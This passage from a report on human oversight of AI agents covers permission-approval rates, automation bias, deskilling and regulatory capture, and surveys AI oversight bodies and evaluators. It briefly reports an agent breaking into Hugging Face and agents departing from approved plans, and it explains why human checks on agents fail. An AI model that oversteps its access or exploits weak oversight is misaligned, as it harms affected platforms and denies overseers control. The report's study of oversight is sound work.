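- Yan's participants had only 18 requests to judge, and more than a third of them were bad. Anthropic's testers each saw a single bad request, sometimes after more than 50 others, and people miss more targets when targets are rare.
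- Supervising the agent was the whole task in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers were trying to get programming done.
- Yan described the actions in everyday language and had participants judge examples beforehand. A programmer must work out what a command will do.

Most real use of coding agents is closer to Anthropic's conditions in these respects. But Yan's result suggests that people can be reasonably good at refusing an agent's requests when there are few of them and the consequences are clear, although four in ten of the unwanted actions still went ahead.

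### Why do people reject plans but approve commands?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In March it had reported 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for the work ahead.

Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if dangerous commands are rare, so the 97%, like doctors' override rates, does not by itself show carelessness. Other usage data are better evidence that people find the requests a nuisance. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off.

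People reject plans at 13 times the rate they reject individual commands, so they don't simply approve whatever an agent puts in front of them. A plan arrives before the work begins, when the user is not in the middle of something else. It describes the task in terms of the user's goal, so they can judge it without working out what a line of code does. Rejecting a plan is also useful, because the agent can then produce a better one.

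That last point suggests a less encouraging reading, that many rejections may have nothing to do with danger. A user who wants a different design will reject a safe plan, but taste rarely affects whether to run a routine command. People who ask for plans may also be more careful already. To find out whether people review plans more effectively than commands, researchers would have to hide dangerous steps in some plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

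Even a careful review of an agent's plan is not enough, because the agent may not follow it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how an agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and can make errors at both steps. It can make a wrong assumption about the goal, or meet an error halfway through and improvise. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that some treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving the plan could then become a reason for them to check the actions less closely.

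### Finished work that looks right

Users can also check the result once the agent has finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a mistake that caused a visible failure, and sometimes contained one that passed all the automatic checks.

Participants easily found mistakes that caused visible failures, but they often missed those that didn't and remained highly confident in the work. Many had made some effort to check it, but some ran general tests that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

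In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said they rarely looked closely at an agent's work unless something had gone wrong. This is a sensible way to save time if faults are usually obvious, but it offers no protection against an agent that deletes the wrong records without causing an error message.

A clearer display may not help people check an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people verify this work. The existing display was a long list of steps and summaries, and participants using it missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A company that judged the new interface by speed or user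 satisfaction would have overestimated its benefit.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave subject experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

### Does relying on AI weaken the skill to check it?

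In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the *ironies of automation*. As a machine takes over more of a job, its human operator gets less practice and knows less about what is happening. But the operator still has to step in when the machine fails, which tends to happen in the unusual cases that demand the most skill.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Programmers who used to write code now approve the agent's code, so they spend less time looking for evidence, questioning assumptions and solving problems. They gradually lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work, and beginners may never develop those skills.

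Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could feed back into the AI. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired or deskilled users approve whatever sounds fluent, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which makes careful checking even harder. This can happen without any developer intending it, because what users approve can differ from what is correct. Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a possibility and do not show it happening.

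Bainbridge's argument is consistent with a more reliable machine being safer overall. Suppose an agent makes ten serious mistakes in 1,000 tasks and its user catches 60% of them, so four get through. A better agent makes one, but its user has become complacent and catches only 20% of mistakes, so an average of 0.8 get through. The user is safer than before but contributes much less to that safety, and would be poorly prepared if an unfamiliar kind of task raised the agent's error rate again.

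The evidence that AI use erodes skill is suggestive but thinner than the evidence for automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite several kinds:

- **Medical work.** A 2025 study at several hospitals by Budzyń and colleagues examined whether endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel, lost skill after working with AI. This is close to the question that matters for oversight, but the study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals might have affected the results.
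- **Brain activity.** People who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. That may only mean that they were doing less of the work at the time, and it does not show that they had lost the ability to do it.
- **Personal accounts.** Developers describe feeling distant from the code they have to review. One of the people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed similarly said that their coding skills were "getting rusty". People may be poor judges of their own decline, in either direction.

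In experiments by Spatola (2026), described in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, people relied more on an AI over time when it gave direct answers instead of helping them think a problem through. When it later gave wrong answers, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. The cause may be more a habit of trusting the AI than a loss of skill. A warning might break such a habit, but people need practice to recover a lost skill.

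Critics of the deskilling argument expect people to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often over many steps and at high speed. This is a good reason to think agents are harder to oversee, but it does not show that people's skills will keep declining.

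The risk may be greatest for people who are still learning. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. They presumably gained much of that experience by reading scans without AI. If trainees now learn with an AI's answer in front of them, hospitals cannot assume that 15 years of practice will make them equally good at noticing its mistakes.

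## Why do overseers come to favour those they oversee?

A captured overseer may notice a fault and still let it through, because refusing would be against their own interests or because they have come to share the developer's view. Capture can also lead overseers to skip the checks entirely. Some pollution auditors in India, for example, apparently reported readings they had never taken.

### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

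The economist Stigler (1971) gave the best-known explanation of capture. He treated regulation as something industries want and politicians supply, and asked how relatively small groups manage to get it. In a hypothetical example, a rule costs each of 10 million households $5 a year and brings ten companies $5 million each. Each company can afford lawyers and lobbyists to defend the rule, while a household would spend more than $5 worth of time reading it.

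Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that companies can also offer politicians campaign money, jobs for party members and business contracts. Stigler therefore saw little point in scolding regulators. He thought that to get a different railway commission, the public would have to change its political support and reward commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers".

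Stigler also wrote that industry acquires regulation "as a rule", a claim that later events made hard to defend. By the early 1980s the United States had removed many of the rules that protected airlines and trucking companies from competition, and had adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. The economist Sam Peltzman revised the theory in 1976. In Peltzman's version, regulators balance the support they can win from industry against what they can win from consumers. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that the evidence of political distortion is overwhelming, but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

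Concentrated interests explain why regulators face constant pressure, but not who wins. AI overseers are likely to face similar pressure, because one developer profits from an early release while the risk may fall on everyone.

### Facts, friends and status

Information and culture can lead to capture even without money. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, treats both as routes separate from incentives such as donations and future jobs.

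In *information capture*, a company shapes what its overseer knows. It may influence which questions reach the agenda, or control the facts needed to answer them. It can also supply too much information, a problem the legal scholar Wendy Wagner has written about. Suppose a developer gives a three-person team 20,000 pages of test records. At two minutes a page, each person would need more than five working weeks to read their share. The developer has hidden nothing, but the team will probably rely on the developer's own summary.

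The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea of *cultural capture*, which works through shared identity, personal relationships and status. Overseers may trust people who seem like themselves, avoid upsetting friends, or defer to people their profession admires. For example, an evaluator who trained alongside a developer's staff may find the staff's explanation of a worrying test result more convincing than the same explanation from a stranger. The evaluator would still sincerely believe what they report.

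### A lenient decision is not proof

An overseer who approves something harmful may have been captured, but may instead have had too little time, missed the danger or made a reasonable judgment that turned out badly. Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on FDA deadlines, and the historian David Moss therefore argue that anyone alleging capture should show that the industry intended to turn regulation to its own advantage and that its efforts worked.

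Stigler's own evidence shows why this standard is useful. In the 1930s, US states with shorter railway hauls set stricter limits on the size and weight of trucks. Stigler took this as a sign of the railways' influence, since trucks competed with them most on short routes. But Carpenter points out that states with long hauls may have had fewer people. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people on emptier roads, so a regulator who cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

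Wei and colleagues define capture similarly, as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Most of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, though many were concerned about the industry's influence.

Requiring proof of intent protects honest overseers from loose accusations, but it works poorly for cultural capture. Two old colleagues can reach a comfortable agreement without either trying to influence the other, and the public is no safer than if they had tried. Intent matters when deciding whom to blame, but when designing a system of oversight, it matters more whether the overseer's decisions favour the overseen.

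### What would keep an overseer honest?

Where somebody does offer a favour, economists can describe the temptation with a simple condition. An overseer who cares only about money will report honestly if:

**chance of discovery × loss if discovered ≥ value of the favour**

Suppose an evaluator who conceals a problem will get a future job worth $50,000 more than their next best option. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the evaluator must stand to lose at least $1 million if caught to offset that gain, because 5% of $1 million is $50,000.

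| Chance of discovery | Smallest loss that outweighs a $50,000 favour |
|---|---|
| 1% | $5 million |
| 5% | $1 million |
| 20% | $250,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 |

The idea goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture 2*, sets out their model for police, auditors and similar officials. An official earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* elsewhere. A corrupt official gains a bribe *b* but has a chance *p* of being caught, losing both the job and the bribe. Honesty and corruption are equally attractive when:

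**w = p × v + (1 − p) × (b + w)**

Rearranging gives:

**w − v = b × (1 − p) ÷ p**

To deter an official from taking a $50,000 bribe with a 5% chance of discovery, the job must be worth $950,000 more than the alternative. An official who was caught would then lose $1 million, including the bribe. Ignoring interest, the job would have to pay $47,500 a year more than the alternative for 20 years.

Few employers will pay such a premium, so improving detection is usually the more practical way to satisfy the condition. Higher pay also does nothing if nobody checks. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found in 2003 that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

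The threat of dismissal is weaker still when an overseer's next job would pay more than their current one. US patent examiners with about two years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. For an examiner who qualifies for such a job, *w − v* is negative. The risk of losing a licence or a good reputation might still deter them.

### Why inspectors and workers collude

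Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied the same problem with three parties: someone who wants information, a supervisor who collects it, and an agent whose work the supervisor checks. In one example, a factory worker makes parts and an inspector tests a sample. The employer sees how many parts arrive but not how many are faulty.

If the inspector and worker cannot trade favours, the employer can pay the inspector a fixed wage. The inspector then gains nothing by lying, and the employer can use the reports to set the worker's pay. But if they can trade favours, the worker has a reason to share some of that pay with an inspector who hides faults. In this extreme example, the inspector's reports become worthless, whatever the employer pays. The employer can do better by basing the inspector's pay partly on another sign of quality, such as customers' complaints.

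The favours overseers receive are rarely cash, which is easy to use as evidence. Workers may cause less trouble for a foreman who protects them, and companies may hire officials they have dealt with. A defence contractor can always say it hired an official for their talent, and sometimes this will be true. Although the new job is public, nobody can prove it was a reward, so the chance of discovery stays low.

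Tirole argues that supervisors and the people they supervise can more easily keep exchanging favours when their relationship is long, because each side has time to repay the other. Organisations may therefore move supervisors between jobs or bring in outside consultants, even though newcomers know less about the work.

### Capture without a bargain

Much of capture does not fit the incentive condition, which assumes that overseers know what they are concealing and weigh the consequences. A culturally captured overseer has nothing to conceal, so a larger penalty for concealment would not change their report. Others may treat a company leniently without being promised anything, because they might want a job there one day and would rather not annoy anyone. Tirole also mentions loyalty and the reluctance to hurt someone face to face.

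The condition can also be too pessimistic, because many officials care about their agency's mission and would refuse a favour even if they were sure of getting away with it. And it assumes that whoever receives the report wants the truth. At the US Patent Office, supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions. But the supervisors are themselves rewarded for output, which rejections slow down, so they have little reason to look for undue leniency.

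Some psychologists doubt that incentives can solve the problem. Max Bazerman and colleagues have argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, changing who pays the auditor might make little difference. A large experiment in India tested this.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to its environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking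 all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reform that made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work.
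- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Under that system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as above the legal limit for soot and other particles in the air. The colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

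| Share of particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The independent checks showed that most of the plants were far from the values their auditors reported. Without those checks, this clustering might have looked innocent, since an owner who wants to save money may clean up a factory just enough to comply.

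Across all the pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from attracting better auditors. This also suggests that auditors can be impartial under the right incentives. The experiment is weaker evidence about sincere bias, because an auditor who invents a reading presumably knows they are doing so.

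Honest reports also led factories to pollute less, but mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The plants responded this way because the regulator warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

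### How far the Gujarat result goes

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when the bonuses began, which is some separate evidence that the bonuses helped. But the researchers did not introduce the bonuses at random, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the jump.

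The checks were probably a stronger deterrent than you would expect from a 20% rate. An auditor who invents one reading has an 80% chance of escaping a check, but if the checks are independent, inventing ten reduces that chance to about 11%.

Auditors mainly stood to lose repeat business worth only a few hundred dollars per plant, so modest bonuses and the threat of exclusion could outweigh that loss. A job offer worth tens of thousands of dollars would be harder to counter. The reform also depended on a second team being able to repeat the measurement. A second team can rerun a test of an AI model, but it cannot measure whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

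The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) finds robust evidence that corruption responds to incentives, but also that reforms often lose force as officials find ways around them. Still, a tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

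### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on the ratings, and in many countries regulators do too. But before the 2008 financial crisis, the company selling a bond usually chose the agency and paid for the rating, as in Gujarat's old audit system. The agencies gave top grades to many complex securities built from US mortgages, which they later downgraded heavily.

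Those mistakes alone do not prove capture, because the agencies could have honestly misjudged the housing market, as many investors did with their own money. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help distinguish error from conflict of interest.

Griffin and Tang (2011) compared the business-oriented ratings team at one rating agency with its internal surveillance team. Both had judged collateralised debt obligations, securities that bundle many debts together. The surveillance team was more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. So at least part of the agency understood the risk better than its ratings suggested.

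Strobl and Xia (2011) compared credit ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. An honest difference in method would not obviously produce that pattern.

Reputation failed to restrain the rating agencies, even though a rating that nobody trusts is worthless to the company buying it. The restraint should have been especially strong because the market had only a few large agencies, each with a valuable name to protect. But an agency earns the fee for a generous rating today, while the damage to its name may come years later or never.

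In 2008 New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that companies would pay for ratings up front. An agency could then give a disappointing grade without losing that fee, but it could still lose the next one because the company could choose another agency.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

The *revolving door* is the movement of staff between regulators and the industries they regulate. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) tests whether it affects decisions, using about a million US patent applications from 2001 to 2015. The study links each decision to the examiner who made it, and each departing examiner to the firm that hired them. Most of these were law firms that file applications for inventors. The firm's name appears on the cover sheet of every letter between it and the examiner.

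Patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them than for other firms, compared with an overall grant rate of 63%. The lower figure comes from comparisons that allow for lasting differences between examiners and between firms, so neither an examiner's general leniency nor a firm's unusually good applications can explain it.

An examiner might still favour a firm for an innocent reason, such as admiring its work, and later join it for the same reason. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that this explanation would not predict:

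- **Neighbouring firms.** Examiners were also more lenient towards firms in the same postal area as their future employer, by about five points in the strictest comparison. These firms never hired them but were plausible places to apply.
- **The job market.** The favour to future employers averaged about 7 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.
- **Home ties.** Examiners who left tended to take jobs near their old universities, and had granted more patents to firms nearby. Examiners who stayed at the Patent Office showed no such pattern.

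The favoured patents also appear to be worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27% less often, and citations are a common, if rough, measure of quality. Examiners also went easier on their future employers' claims. They normally make applicants add about 65 words to the shortest independent claim, which narrows what the patent covers, but they made these firms add 11 to 14 fewer.

This evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard, since it shows a consistent bias towards particular firms and probable harm to the public. It does not show that the firms intended the bias. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply explicit deals, and that social norms or tacit understandings would produce the same pattern.

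Favouritism may still do less damage at the Patent Office than lack of time. Examiners who left for patent firms handled only 7% of the applications. Even if all of those had received the full 11.9-point benefit, the overall grant rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. This calculation may understate the favouritism because it leaves out examiners who hoped for a job and never got one, but Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving every examiner as much time as junior ones get would lower the grant rate by about 14 points.

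### Does hiring from industry bring expertise?

Many people defend the revolving door because regulators need staff who understand the industry. Wei and colleagues write that in AI policy, industry can give regulators technical knowledge and information about what companies are doing. An overseer with no ties to the industry may be independent but unable to recognise a misleading test.

The prospect of a better job can also encourage good work, because a law firm may want a former official who knows the rules thoroughly and has beaten strong opponents. DeHaan and colleagues (2015), cited by Tabakovic and Wollmann, found that law firms defending companies against the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hired its harsher prosecutors. Studies of bank examiners have also tended to find no evidence of capture.

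The patent data partly support this defence. Patents granted by examiners who later joined patent firms received about 6 to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, which suggests that these examiners made better decisions overall, except when they favoured future employers. Elisabeth Kempf found a similar pattern among credit analysts. Those who later went to work for companies they had rated were more accurate overall, but gave those companies slightly higher ratings.

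These findings suggest that the same official can be a better overseer in general but a worse one towards a few possible future employers. This can happen because competence impresses every employer, but a favour impresses only the company that receives it. Researchers who measure only an official's average toughness can therefore miss capture, and those who look only at how officials treat future employers can miss the benefits of expertise.

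*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) contrasts research from several parts of the US government and finds that moving between government and industry can look desirable in one and harmful in another. Tabakovic and Wollmann likewise decline to recommend a ban on moving to industry. Talented people might not join the Patent Office if they could not leave for the jobs that suit them best, and those who did might not work as hard.

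Being tough also improves overseers' job prospects more when outsiders can see their work. An SEC lawyer wins or loses cases in public, so future employers can judge the lawyer's skill. An evaluator who examines an unreleased AI model under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to show the work to anyone except the developer.

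## Are the bodies that oversee AI developers independent and well staffed?

At the end of 2026, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a public body that examines the most advanced AI models, with very different budgets and powers. Private evaluators and the developers' own safety staff do much of the remaining checking.

### The US testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025 but left its duties much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The center evaluates models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and works with companies on voluntary standards and agreements. According to Financial Express' *Who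 is Arvind Raman?*, its scientists examine unreleased models from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The US AI safety centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). If each employee cost $400,000 a year in pay, computing and overheads, its budget would cover 25 people.

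The centre also has no permanent director. One director left within days of starting in April 2026. The Associated Press reports a dismissal, while Arab48's *اضطراب في قيادة الذكاء الاصطناعي يربك رقابة واشنطن على النماذج الأميركية* (2026), an Arabic-language article that draws on TechCrunch, reports a resignation linked to past ties with Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without a public explanation. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent institute, is filling in.

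The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report in The Information that the administration plans to move three senior officials there. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

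Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

According to Arab48, a recent executive order lets the government review the risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agrees. In September, President Trump also asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

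A voluntary scheme lets each developer decide whether to take part, and the company with the most worrying model has the most reason to refuse. However, refusing may be risky when the same government can impose harsher measures. In June the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic. Financial Express connects them to a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, whereas *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish news site Dagens PS, attributes them to worries about a model's hacking abilities.

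### London and Brussels

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Several of its leaders came from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their experience helps the institute understand what it is testing, but sharing a background with developers is also one way cultural capture happens.

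The institute also accepts some industry money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announces £5.6 million from OpenAI, and further support from Microsoft, for the institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under control and has more than £27 million in total. OpenAI's contribution equals about 8% of the institute's yearly budget. The money pays for research, not for tests of OpenAI's models, so the conflict of interest is milder than when a factory pays its own auditor. But the institute still has some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it hopes for a second contribution.

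The EU AI Office is the only one of the three that can compel developers to cooperate. It is part of the European Commission and alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate these models' developers, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

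The office used the powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

The European Commission's AI Office has few staff to oversee AI developers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety. The two figures probably cover mostly the same people. New hiring would bring the whole office to about 165 people, according to Forkast.

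Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. To reach 160 from 36, the unit would have to grow by about 45% a year for four years. The gap may be smaller, because people elsewhere in the office also supervise these models, for example on copyright.

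Dagens PS blames slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot match private AI salaries. Senior posts have also been hard to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser and can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

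Thirty-six people may be enough if the unit focuses on a few companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger AI safety, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. If there were six such companies, the unit would have six people for each. Six people could read a safety report closely and question the developer about it, but they would struggle to repeat many of the tests behind it.

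### Capture by industry or direction by politicians?

A captured overseer makes the decisions companies want. An overseer under political direction instead makes the decisions a minister or president wants, which may be lenient or harsh towards the industry, or may favour one company over another. Some political direction is legitimate, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a testing centre. It becomes a safety problem when politicians change or suppress findings instead of openly deciding how to respond to them.

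Recent events in the United States fit the two explanations to different degrees:

| Event in 2026 | Capture by industry? | Direction by politicians? |
|---|---|---|
| The testing centre lost a director, reportedly over past ties to Anthropic | Poor fit, because the departure removed a link to industry | Good fit |
| Export restrictions affected Anthropic | Poor fit for the industry as a whole, though rivals may have gained | Good fit |
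| The president asked companies to police themselves | Good fit | Good fit |
| The centre stopped publishing reports | Possible | Possible |

OpenAI's behaviour also doesn't fit a simple account of capture. It asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which a company that simply wanted a weak overseer would not do. However, it might still prefer a federal tester that cannot block releases over a stricter alternative.

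Industry can also influence an agency through the politicians who direct it. Trump initially put David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan in charge of AI policy. Both were technology investors rather than specialists in testing models. They have since left those posts, but Sacks sits on the president's technology advisory council. In such cases, a rule that keeps testers from taking jobs in industry would do little good, because the pressure comes from the people who direct the agency.

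The European Commission faces a different kind of political pressure, from the US government. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If the AI Office's staff found a serious breach by an American developer, the Commission could still drop the case to avoid a trade dispute, even if the developer had never lobbied anyone in Brussels.

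Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, which brings secrecy. Without published reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the government's centre has found no problems, problems that companies fixed, or problems that somebody decided to ignore.

### Outside evaluators

Private groups could make up for some of this, but they depend on developers too. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which an agent powered by two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

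*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics questioned METR's ties to the company. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and it has said that it takes no funding from the companies that build the most advanced models. Curi reports no evidence that these ties affected the findings.

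Some critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Friends at a company might make an evaluator too lenient, but a strong belief that AI is dangerous might make the same evaluator too severe. The ties alone do not show whether an evaluator's reports are biased, or in which direction.

Evaluators that refuse developers' money still depend on them for access. Developers can limit what outside evaluators see or stop working with them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that an auditor may believe that future work, or continued access, depends on favourable findings. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator ten days with a model but no internal records. The evaluator might honestly report no problems because the evidence of one was in those records. If the report is harsh, the developer might offer only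 five days next time.

AI companies and safety officials defend the close ties by pointing out that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier laboratories are well suited to judge what models can do. The evidence on patent examiners gives this defense some support, because those who left for industry seemed to make better decisions except when a future employer was involved. An evaluation group could therefore hire former laboratory staff but keep them off investigations of companies they have worked for or hope to join. Evaluators have already proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover recusal, access to models and pay that depends on the result.

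Evaluators from outside this small community present other difficulties. Businesses such as the defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, says many evaluations focus on performance and leave out matters such as how often a model creates security holes in software. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. A competitor would have the expertise and no reason to be lenient, but it might exaggerate faults or learn trade secrets, and few companies would let it examine their models closely.

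Even a fully independent evaluator may lack good tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Earlier methods might check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so miss a serious mistake it made while booking it.

### Who will audit developers in Illinois?

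An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

The auditors' independence will depend heavily on who chooses and pays them. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, Illinois will repeat the arrangement that failed with Gujarat's pollution auditors. AI auditors could be much more tempted to please their clients, because there are so few of them. A Gujarat auditor who lost a factory could look for another, but an AI auditor with five possible clients might lose a fifth of its income if one left.

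Suppose an audit is worth $2 million a year in profit and the auditor expects to keep the client for five years. A favourable report then protects $10 million. If there is a 5% chance that anyone discovers a concealed problem, the auditor would need to stand to lose $200 million for concealment to be unprofitable, which is more than most specialist firms are worth. Personal integrity and professional pride might still keep the auditor honest despite the financial incentive to conceal the problem.

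Illinois could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat reform. The state would still need someone able to check the auditors' work, and few institutions could rerun even a fifth of the tests on an advanced AI model.

Auditors without a financial interest may also be hard to find, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors own no direct stake in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose any stake. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluations, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Disclosure lets readers discount a suspicious report, but it doesn't make the auditor less dependent on the client.

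### Safety staff on the company's payroll

A company's own safety staff can examine a model earlier and in more detail than any outsider, but their employer sets their budget, decides their promotions and can overrule them.

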